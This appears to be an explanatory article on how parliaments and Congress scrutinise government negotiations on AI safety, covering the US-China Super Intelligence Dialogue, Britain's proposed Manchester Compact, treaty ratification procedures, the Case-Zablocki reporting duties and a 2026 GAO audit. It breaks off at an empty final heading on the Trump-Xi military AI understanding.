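# Parliamentary oversight of government negotiations on AI safety

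## What governments are negotiating on AI safety, and with whom

Legislatures oversee AI safety negotiations by trying to find out what their governments are agreeing to, questioning ministers and officials about it and sometimes seeking to change the outcome. The executive, meaning ministers, presidents and their officials, negotiates with other governments and with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The talks concern the dangers of those models: cyberattacks, weapons, accidents that cross borders and people losing control of the systems altogether. Very few of these talks have led to a treaty, so parliaments seldom get to vote on accepting a binding agreement, which is their usual chance to have a say.

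As of the end of 2026, the United States and China have opened a regular dialogue on AI safety, and Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a common position on the subject in 2027.

### The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. By July officials were planning a September meeting, the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The meeting took place in New York as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.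 Holding the talks within trade consultations makes it less obvious who in Congress should oversee them, because the committees that oversee the Treasury and trade policy are mostly not the ones that oversee diplomacy, technology or intelligence.

On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the US and China had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and open a bilateral channel for incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which both leaders agreed to use, though the term usually means a system far beyond human ability.) American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet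 does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to report to the other.

The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed more exchanges with Washington but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI.

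Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November, which ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether the delegations met that day. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, described several rounds of preparatory contact, in person and online, over the dialogue's agenda, participants and topics. The presidents'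 next meeting, their fourth of the year, is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister, that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models with their developers' voluntary cooperation. AISI's experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that AI development without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's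 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The proposal has four parts, which Burnham calls guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know of the dangers, and report incidents promptly.
- Independent experts are able to verify that companies keep those dangers under control.
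- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

These aims leave most of the hard questions open, including which experts count as independent and what a developer must report, to whom, and how fast. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, which opens only two weeks after Burnham's appearance. Leaders would then adopt the Compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act.

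In an earlier speech, in September, he praised the small working groups that the G20 formed in the 2008 financial crisis, which settled principles for each country to carry out at home, ABC Color reported in *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The agreement he has in mind therefore seems much closer to a political declaration than a treaty. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* stresses that the Compact is only a British proposal for now. It also faces an obstacle because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reported.

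### Companies at the table

Governments negotiate with AI developers too, often at the same events. The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, opened with a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023) reports that the declaration called for developers to be more open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with companies to work together on testing models before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection promised to "deepen access" to their models, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

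Six months later Britain and South Korea secured commitments from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below a threshold. The companies were to define the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

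Some contacts are less formal. Two days before he faced the Liaison Committee, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street, he pressed them on what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. Governments also sign memoranda of understanding with individual companies, which are usually non-binding records of what both sides intend to do. A legislature that monitors only diplomats will miss many of these discussions and agreements.

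### The stages of a negotiation

International negotiations tend to follow a common order, though informal ones skip steps or run them together.

| Stage | What the executive does | Where a legislature can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Settles its aims and the limits of what it will concede | Debates the aims, asks to see them or attaches conditions |
| Rounds | Meets the other side and trades proposals | Receives briefings, questions ministers, sends observers |
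| Draft text | Agrees wording, usually through officials | Comments on the draft, if the executive shares it |
| Signature | Signs or adopts the finished text | Holds hearings, but can rarely alter the wording |
| Ratification | Formally accepts a signed treaty as binding | Votes, delays or sets conditions, depending on the constitution |
| Implementation | Changes rules, spends money, reports and revises | Passes laws, controls budgets, investigates results |

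Legislators can change an agreement most at the mandate stage, when little has been written down. By the time it is signed, they can read all of it but change almost nothing. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day, after the countries had agreed it. The Manchester Compact is still close to the mandate stage, so the House of Commons has about a year to press its views. The US-China dialogue has reached the negotiating rounds, with no public draft.

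AI agreements may need constant revision, so their implementation deserves more attention than it usually gets. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such a limit goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient. One proposal would therefore have governments meet at least once a year to review it, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. A parliament could approve such a treaty and then have no say over changes to the limit, which determines the models the treaty covers, unless it reserved that power at the start.

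### Three legal forms

A negotiation between governments can produce a treaty, an executive agreement or a non-binding instrument. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, normally after ratification; the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the main example in this field. In the United States, an executive agreement also binds the country internationally, but the president makes it without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. The legal authority for it may come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A non-binding instrument, such as a declaration, a memorandum or an understanding, creates only political commitments. Most AI safety diplomacy so far has produced non-binding instruments, and Scholefield and colleagues note that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or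 broad principles.

Oversight rules usually depend on a document's legal category rather than its importance. A treaty commonly triggers a vote or a waiting period in parliament, while a declaration may trigger no oversight at all. For executive agreements, the US Congress relies mainly on reports from the executive. Because the executive normally decides which form to seek, in practice it also decides how much scrutiny it will face.

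Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between the NATO states and China to limit the computation that developers may use to train a model, and asks how a country would leave it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw as the treaty's own terms provide or with the consent of all the other parties. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken to date. Legislators would have a formal say at ratification and some time to object before a withdrawal took effect. If governments put the same limit in a declaration instead, a president could accept it and drop it a week later without needing a legislative vote on either decision.

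There is still a decent case for non-binding declarations. Governments can agree them quickly and revise them as the technology changes, and the United States and China both joined the one at Bletchley. But these advantages come from skipping the stage where legislatures have the most formal power.

### Why executives want secrecy and legislatures want access

Negotiators in any field keep their positions private because a government that reveals its fallback position will probably end up with it, and because the other side will speak less frankly if it expects to read its words in a newspaper. Negotiators on AI also have technical secrets to protect. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was leading China by at least a year and "I'm not looking to open it up", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An official who explained in an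 open hearing which failures would trigger an alert through the incident channel might also reveal which weaknesses American experts had found in their own country's models.

Legislators have their own reasons for wanting to know what is being negotiated, since they pass the laws and approve the money needed to carry out commitments, and they answer to voters for the results. Their goals may also be quite different from the negotiators'. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development, while Trump says that the country will not be "putting on brakes". Sometimes legislators have no document to request. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA it appeared in no written statement after the talks. It became public because Bessent described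 it on television.

### Cabinet committees and parliamentary committees

Burnham also told the Liaison Committee that he was creating an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. Unlike a parliamentary committee, a cabinet committee is part of the executive. Its ministers settle government policy, normally in private, and then defend it together. The new committee is to pursue the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. It would be a natural place to decide Britain's mandate for the Compact, though 10 Downing Street did not mention that task or name any other members.

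A parliamentary committee is separate from the government and consists of legislators, usually from several parties, who question ministers. Examples include the Liaison Committee and subject committees, which each scrutinise a single department or policy area and are called select committees in the House of Commons. The AI Cabinet Committee, however thorough it turns out to be, is part of the government whose work it checks.

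### Four tests for a committee arrangement

Four tests help to compare the many ways legislatures have tried to follow negotiations. The most basic is what information a committee gets and when. A rough account of the negotiating mandate can be more useful than the full signed text, because members receive it early enough to act on it.

Another test is whether the arrangement brings public opinion into the talks. Negotiators need to learn what citizens think while there is still time to use it, which takes more than holding meetings in public. Finke finds it plausible that the public in the United States and Britain supports limiting AI development, but notes that most countries have little data, so a committee may have to gather the evidence itself.

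Secrecy is the test that governments care about most. Members and their staff must be able to protect what they learn, since one leak can damage a negotiating position and give officials a reason to stop sharing information. The remaining test is independence from companies. Company capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with instead of the public, and it can happen without money or bad faith. A committee that can understand frontier models only through their developers' explanations is already exposed to it.

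No arrangement is likely to do well on all four criteria. A closed briefing can give members good information and keep it secure, but voters learn nothing from it. A committee may learn about a model much faster from the developer's engineers than from officials, but inviting them may make the committee somewhat less independent.

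## Parliamentary votes on signed treaties

Most constitutions let legislators refuse at least some treaties after signature. Britain's gives them less power than most. Parliament can object to a treaty within a fixed period, but if it does nothing, the government may ratify without its approval.

The arrangement dates from 1924, when Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister, promised that the government would publish treaties and wait at least 21 days before ratifying them. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* calls this a negative procedure, because ministers need no vote in their favour. Part 2 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 turned the promise into law without changing it much.

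### From laying to ratification

The process starts when a minister lays the treaty, which means formally presenting it to both Houses with an explanatory memorandum. The Act covers only treaties that need ratification. Jill Barrett, who led the Foreign Office's work on this part of the Act, said in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) for 1 April that this was because the drafters copied the Ponsonby rule, which had left out treaties that take effect on signature. Jack Straw, then justice secretary, had first considered a vote on every treaty, but there was little enthusiasm for it in Parliament, and the ministers who manage parliamentary business objected.

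The Act sets no deadline for ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament after signing it. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on match-fixing in December 2018 and laid it on 4 June 2026.

Parliament then has 21 sitting days, counting only days on which both Houses sit. For the match-fixing convention, this period ended on 13 July, according to *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* (Johnson, 2026), a letter asking for more time. Barrett put the minimum at five calendar weeks, and a recess can extend the period to several months.

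The House of Lords International Agreements Committee, set up in 2020, examines the treaty during that period. It can draw the House's special attention to a treaty or report it for information, according to UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. The Commons has no equivalent committee, and its subject committees look at treaties in their own fields when they have time, so unelected members do the systematic work.

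Either House may resolve that the government should not ratify a treaty. If the Lords do so, a minister can lay a statement of reasons and ratify anyway. If the Commons does, the statement starts another period of 21 sitting days in which MPs can object again, as UK Parliament's *Treaty* sets out. In theory, MPs could block ratification indefinitely by repeating their objection. *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith, 2025) reports that MPs have never voted against ratification and that the Lords have done so only once, in January 2024, when peers wanted further guarantees before the government ratified the agreement to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Ministers ratified it that April.

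The Commons' power also depends on getting a debate, and the government controls most of the timetable. In PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, the chairs of two parliamentary committees complained that ministers had refused time to debate the agreement with Mauritius on the Chagos Islands and trade agreements with Australia and New Zealand. Ponsonby had promised in 1924 to find time whenever another party formally asked for it. When the responsible minister was pressed in March 2026 on whether the government still felt bound by his rule, she said only that she did not know why the Commons had been denied its Chagos debate.

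Ministers can also extend the scrutiny period. In May 2026 they added 10 sitting days for a convention creating a claims commission for Ukraine, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The UK Government's *Statement CraG extension Macolin Convention* (2026) then granted the 15 sitting days that the committee had requested for a convention on match-fixing, which moved the deadline to 13 October. In exceptional cases ministers can ratify a treaty without waiting. They used that power for a 2025 migration treaty with France, and the committee accepted that the treaty had to apply immediately.

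### The 2025 inquiry and the argument over flexibility

After five years working within these limits, the International Agreements Committee published *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* on 11 September 2025. The report called the procedure "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability", according to wired-gov's summary, *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025).

The most practical complaint was a lack of time. The committee needs to find witnesses, hear them, write a report and leave the House time to debate it, all before the deadline. It had just over three weeks to report on the Chagos agreement. Lord Hannay, one of its members, admitted "with some shame" that it had sent the House a report on another treaty without taking any evidence.

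The committee also objected that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form. Ministers can choose a memorandum instead of a treaty. Even after Parliament has examined a treaty, later amendments, such as changes to the computation limit in an AI treaty, may not go through the same procedure.

Most of the recommendations were modest. The committee wanted earlier information, better explanatory memoranda and a public register of significant non-binding instruments. It asked ministers to grant one extension of up to 21 sitting days whenever it gave reasons for requesting one, unless they had an operational reason to refuse. In the longer term, it wanted a law requiring Parliament's consent to significant treaties. Alexander Horne, a former parliamentary lawyer, has drafted a bill that would require this.

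The House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* records that the government responded on 3 December. The government accepted many of the practical suggestions but rejected legislation, arguing that the Act "strikes a careful balance" between the two sides. Peers debated the exchange on 16 March 2026, and Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) reproduces the debate.

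Baroness Chapman, the Foreign Office minister, made the case for flexibility. The present framework lets the government speak for Britain with a single voice and act nimbly while the world becomes more complex and fast-moving. Some treaties come with deadlines that both sides have agreed, and Britain has to move at pace to meet its obligations. A compulsory vote in favour would risk limiting ministers' freedom to negotiate effectively. Parliament can already vote against a treaty and question ministers, and it has as long to do so as Canada's parliament and longer than Australia's or New Zealand's. The Conservative front bench also opposed fundamental reform. Its own government had argued in 2024 that guaranteed debates would "undermine the royal prerogative and remove flexibility", The Press and Journal reported. (The royal prerogative is the set of powers, treaty-making among them, that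 ministers exercise in the Crown's name.)

Lord Goldsmith, the committee's outgoing chair, did not dispute that ministers need some latitude, but he objected that the Act lets them decide nearly everything, including the form of an agreement and the time for examining it. Ministers had also long argued that Parliament gets another chance when it passes the laws that put a treaty into effect. Goldsmith answered that many treaties need no such laws, and that by then the government has already settled the policy. Chapman conceded that this later stage was no substitute. Hannay had told ministers the previous June that Canada and Australia copied the British period, which makes the comparison with them circular. The two committee chairs who wrote in PoliticsHome cite evidence that the constitutions of 148 countries require parliament to approve at least some treaties.

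Several peers thought that a real vote would help British negotiators, who could refuse a demand by saying that Parliament would never accept it. This is plausible, though the debate produced little evidence of how often it works.

The committee has the much stronger argument on extra time, because its proposal let ministers refuse whenever they had a good reason. Whether a vote should be compulsory is harder to judge. It would add delay and some risk of defeat, and delay is a real problem when a treaty concerns models that may be out of date within months. But a government with a Commons majority would seldom lose, and countries that hold such votes still conclude plenty of treaties.

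The debate did move ministers slightly. In a letter of 11 May, Chapman (2026) rejected any presumption in favour of 21 extra days but promised to give "appropriate weight" to the committee's requests and to provide reasons for refusing one. That promise is useful given the dispute over Chagos. In the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) for 10 June, a Foreign Office lawyer insisted that the government had explained its refusal, and Goldsmith denied this. The extensions for Ukraine and match-fixing followed soon after the letter. But neither treaty was politically awkward for ministers, so they don't show how a contested AI agreement would fare.

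### The Senate's vote and Australia's treaty committee

The United States, unlike Britain, requires a binding legislative vote on treaties. Its Constitution lets the president make treaties only if "two thirds of the Senators present concur", as quoted in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (2007). With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, which gives its members some influence over what the country accepts even after negotiations have ended.

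Because this vote is hard to win, presidents have a reason to look for alternatives. They can seek approval from simple majorities of both Houses instead, a practice that scholars cited in *The Fate of the Exclusive Treaty Power* (Williams, 2022) trace to the mid-twentieth century. They can also avoid a binding agreement altogether. The Super Intelligence Dialogue has not yet produced a treaty for the Senate to vote on.

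The Senate also has less power over leaving treaties than over joining them. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without the involvement of either chamber, including the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to *The Asymmetrical Nature of the U.S. Treaty*. A president might therefore need 67 Senate votes to join a treaty limiting frontier AI but be able to withdraw from it alone.

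Australia instead relies on a specialised committee, the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties, whose members come from both houses. The committee has written criteria for sorting treaties into three categories. The government uses them to categorise each treaty, but the committee can change the category. The treaty then lies before Parliament for 20, 15 or no sitting days, depending on its category. The committee cannot veto a treaty, but it can spend its time on those that deserve it without leaving the final choice to the government.

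The Australian committee has also been much better at hearing from the public. Horne told the Lords committee that its Australian counterpart received 259 submissions on the latest agreement under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. He could find no published evidence from the British inquiry into a related agreement. The gap must be partly because nuclear-powered submarines are much more controversial in Australia. People who write to committees are not a representative sample of voters, but their submissions give members points to raise with ministers.

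Horne described the Lords committee's staff as very good but very small, without technical expertise on every possible treaty, so the committee relies on outsiders to notice problems. That is a risk with an AI treaty, because many of the people best able to spot a flaw in a testing clause would work for the companies the clause was meant to restrain. AISI's scientists could offer a second opinion, but they work for the government that signed the treaty. The committee would probably have to pay for independent advice, and start looking for it well before the text arrived.

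Secrecy is less of a problem at this stage because the text is public. A minister's reason for rushing may still be sensitive, and Barrett suggested that the government could explain such cases to the committee in confidence.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has to go through these procedures. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe.

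In Britain, ministers must lay the convention before Parliament before they can ratify it. Hannay had complained in the March debate that the government applied the Act to bilateral treaties but not to multilateral ones, but Chapman's letter confirmed that it covers both on the same terms if they need ratification. Parliament cannot start this process itself, and the match-fixing convention, also from the Council of Europe, waited seven and a half years.

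The EU's rules are stricter. Its member governments, meeting in the Council, can conclude the convention only after the European Parliament consents. The parliament votes on the whole text and cannot amend it. Its power to veto the convention also helps it obtain information during talks.

Many other legislatures would be voting on a convention that their governments had no part in negotiating. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or continental East Asia, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee in 2025, but by then negotiators had finished the text that their parliaments could accept or reject.

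### The Manchester Compact as a treaty and as a declaration

Suppose that G20 leaders sign the Manchester Compact on Sunday 28 November 2027, as a treaty that needs ratification, and that British ministers lay it before Parliament the next day. That would be very quick, since they took four months to lay the Ukraine claims convention. Assume also that both Houses sit from Monday to Thursday, which fits the dates for the match-fixing convention, and break for Christmas from 17 December to 4 January.

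| Date | Sitting days used | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2027 | 0 | Ministers lay the Compact |
| 16 December | 11 | Both Houses rise for Christmas |
| 5 January 2028 | 12 | Both Houses return |
| 13 January | 17 | The committee publishes its report |
| 17–20 January | 18–21 | Either House can debate the report and object |
| 21 January | Period over | Ministers may ratify |

The International Agreements Committee normally meets once a week, so it would have about five meetings before its report was due. It would need the last one to agree the text, which would leave four to work out who would verify companies' safety claims, what developers would report after an incident, and whether Britain could enforce any of it. Its staff would be drafting the report at the same time.

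An extension of 15 sitting days would move the deadline to 16 February, or a week later if Parliament took a half-term break. Treating the Compact like a trade agreement would allow more time. Under an informal arrangement from 2022, ministers publish trade agreements on signature but wait to lay them before Parliament. The committee had from September 2025 until January 2026 to examine the agreement with India, according to Westminster Brief's *UK-India* (2026). A similar wait would start the 21 days in March 2028.

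If the Commons voted against the Compact on 20 January and ministers laid their statement on 24 January, the government could not ratify it before the end of February. But such a vote would require MPs from the governing party to defy the prime minister over an agreement named after a British city. American senators would be a more serious obstacle, because 34 of them could keep the United States out.

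The leaders could also write the Compact so that it binds their countries as soon as they sign it. It would still be a treaty, but the British procedure would not apply.

If they adopt the same text as a declaration, as Burnham appears to want, ministers don't have to lay it before Parliament or wait for a set number of sitting days to pass. Chapman (2026), in *Treaties*, told Parliament in April that the government treats such documents like other statements of policy. Ministers may need to bring them to Parliament's attention if they raise questions of public importance, and can keep them confidential if the content is sensitive or the other side wishes. Burnham would presumably publish the Compact and answer questions about it in the Commons. The committee could choose to examine it, but neither House could use the Act to delay it.

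Governments have occasionally replaced a memorandum with a treaty. The Rwanda scheme began as a memorandum, the committee objected, and a treaty followed in December 2023, though the government's defeat in the Supreme Court the month before contributed far more than the committee's objection. The Compact is unlikely to come before a court, so any pressure to make it a treaty would have to come from MPs and peers while the text is still being negotiated.

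## Duties to report informal and non-binding agreements

Legislators who have no vote on an agreement can still require the executive to tell them about it. In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act requires this for executive agreements and, since September 2023, for many non-binding instruments. Britain has no comparable law.

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a subcommittee discovered agreements on military bases and assistance that the executive had made without its knowledge. The Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. Presidents could still avoid this duty by keeping a deal non-binding. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, calls the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran probably the most prominent example. Congress partly closed this gap by amending the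 Act in December 2022.

### What the State Department must report

Every month the Secretary of State must send Congress the full text of all international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments" that the government finalised in the previous month. The texts go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the party leaders in both chambers. The Secretary must also explain the legal authority for each one and report again when it takes effect. Under the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, the text includes annexes, side letters and similar documents, so the executive cannot lawfully report only the main document and withhold the details. Classified material can go in a separate annex.

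A department has 15 days to pass a finished document to the State Department, which then has until the end of the following month to report it to Congress. Congress might not learn until 31 January of an agreement that officials concluded on 1 December. The public can wait longer, because the State Department has 120 days after an agreement takes effect to post it online. It need not publish documents that are classified or that deal with military operations and exercises.

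These duties apply to every department, including the Treasury, which leads the talks between the United States and China. Any agreement Bessent's officials conclude in those talks should therefore reach the two foreign affairs committees. The committees that oversee the Treasury, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies have no right under the Act to receive it.

The State Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), apply the reporting duties only to finished instruments, so members of Congress receive nothing during the talks. Congress may still have time to act if an agreement takes effect months after signature, but a non-binding understanding often starts immediately.

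### How a non-binding instrument qualifies

A non-binding instrument qualifies for reporting if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. The officials who negotiated it usually make that judgement. They consider, among other things, whether the instrument matters to relations with another country, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or interests Congress and the public.

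The State Department has narrowed this test. Under its rules, it will not usually submit texts from the regular work of the G20, or documents that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials, if they are published within 30 days. The Manchester Compact and statements like the September fact sheet on the Super Intelligence Dialogue would therefore probably not appear in a monthly report. Congress loses little if the published text is the whole agreement, but it loses the automatic right to see any private side letter that comes with the text.

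An instrument also qualifies if the chair or ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. The letter needs no committee vote, and the instrument qualifies even if officials consider it insignificant.

The top Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then in the minority, used this power in April 2025. The Secretary of State had announced that El Salvador would detain people removed from the United States, but the terms of the arrangement were not public. The senator requested the text, citing the Act. The State Department then included the diplomatic notes between the two countries in its report for May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The senator obtained the text of a politically contentious deal in about a month,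 but the governments had exchanged the notes in March and people were already in Salvadoran prisons.

A letter cannot make every non-binding instrument reportable. The Act excludes those that officials sign, put into operation or implement under "the authorities relied upon by the Department of Defense", the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The exemption depends on an instrument's legal authority, so an instrument on a military subject is not automatically exempt. For example, the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

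The Congressional Research Service notes that legal scholars nevertheless suspect the exemption excludes many instruments. It may well cover the memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries that the United States and China agreed in September to sign, according to CBS News. It would probably also cover an arrangement between intelligence agencies to warn each other about dangerous models. Legislators have especially good reasons to want to see such documents, because few outsiders will ever be able to check them.

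The other party to a non-binding instrument must also be foreign for the Act to apply. That party can be a company, so the Act could cover an understanding between the US government and a Chinese or French AI developer, but it does not cover one with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The 2026 audit

Congress also told its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check the State Department's compliance every three years for nine years. GAO published the first audit, *International Commitments*, in June 2026. It uses a database of the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, and compares the date of each with the date Congress received it. Hollis notes that 88 of the 311 were non-binding.

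The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Officials concluded one agreement on 4 November 2024, but Congress did not learn of it until the end of March 2025. The auditors also searched the department's website for a random sample of 156 agreements and instruments, and estimated that the department met the 120-day publication deadline only 53% of the time.

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
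|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% |
| Published by July 2025 (estimate) | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 38% | 78% |

Non-binding instruments did better on all three measures, which is encouraging for AI diplomacy. But the auditors counted only unclassified documents that departments had submitted, and did not search for unreported agreements. The audit therefore gives a good idea of how late the reports were, but not of how many agreements were missing from them.

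Some agreements may have gone unreported. The law gave the State Department until September 2023 to set up a way for its staff to flag suspected omissions, but in May 2026 it still had not told them where to do so. Each month it asked departments to reply only if they had a non-binding instrument to report, so officials could not tell a department with nothing to declare from one that had forgotten. GAO interviewed seven departments and agencies, including the Treasury, that had each concluded at least three of the late items.

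Even reports filed on time could contain little information. The department justified the non-binding instruments with the same paragraph about the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy, and its form for other departments included no question about which laws they had relied on. Agreements on AI would also have been hard to find on the website, which spread texts and legal explanations over four pages and offered no search by subject. In April 2026 the pages for non-binding instruments held 54 monthly files, which a visitor might have to open one by one.

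The State Department accepted five of the auditors' seven recommendations, including better tracking of deadlines and a better website. It said it already had the written publication procedures they wanted, and it refused to ask departments to confirm periodically that they had submitted everything, calling this unreasonable. The auditors' draft had said "attest", and the State Department objected that attesting has legal implications and that the Act does not require it. The auditors changed the word to "confirm" and suggested asking once a year.

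The auditors have the better argument on that point. An annual confirmation would take departments little work, and an official who had to sign one would probably look harder for forgotten documents. Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, observes that officials advance their careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for reporting them. GAO's website still lists all seven recommendations as open.

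### Fire alarms and police patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to supervise the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, holding hearings or ordering studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create rules that let citizens and organised groups inspect what officials do, complain about it and go to court. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and direct them to problems somebody cares about.

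GAO's audit was an example of "police patrol" oversight. An example of "fire alarm" oversight came in March 2026, when the publisher of Lawfare, a publication on national security law, sued the State Department over missing agreements. *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (Wilczynski, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleged that the department had stopped publishing the required texts and legal explanations after July 2025, following staff cuts, and that the gaps included deportation deals in Central America and defence agreements in the Middle East. The publisher asked the court to order the department to publish the overdue material.

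The department asked the court to dismiss the case. On 31 August Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected most of its arguments and let the case continue. People who sue must normally show that they have suffered an injury, a requirement that has defeated many challenges to foreign policy. Boasberg held that being denied information that a law requires the government to publish counts as an injury. Some other courts also require proof that lacking the information caused harm, so a higher court could take a narrower view.

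In March, Boasberg had dismissed a suit by legal and immigrant advocacy groups seeking to overturn the El Salvador deal. *Groups Can't Undo Deal Paying El Salvador To Jail Deportees* (Kim, 2026) explains that he did so because the notes were non-binding and gave officials no new powers, so cancelling them would not have stopped the detentions. If his August ruling stands, outsiders may be able to make the government publish a non-binding agreement even when they cannot get a court to cancel it.

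The lawsuit may already have had some effect. The Congressional Research Service found that by 22 September the department had published legal explanations for the months up to July 2026. GAO's audit was also adding pressure, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

Outsiders can challenge a failure to report an agreement only if they know the agreement exists. Lawfare knew what to look for partly because the administration had announced many of its deals. It could not have sued over a private understanding on AI that neither government had mentioned, and the Act gives outsiders no documents when an instrument is classified or exempt. GAO's audit could also miss unreported agreements, because it started from the State Department's own list. The auditors could do better next time by starting from foreign governments' announcements and checking whether each agreement had reached Congress.

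### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

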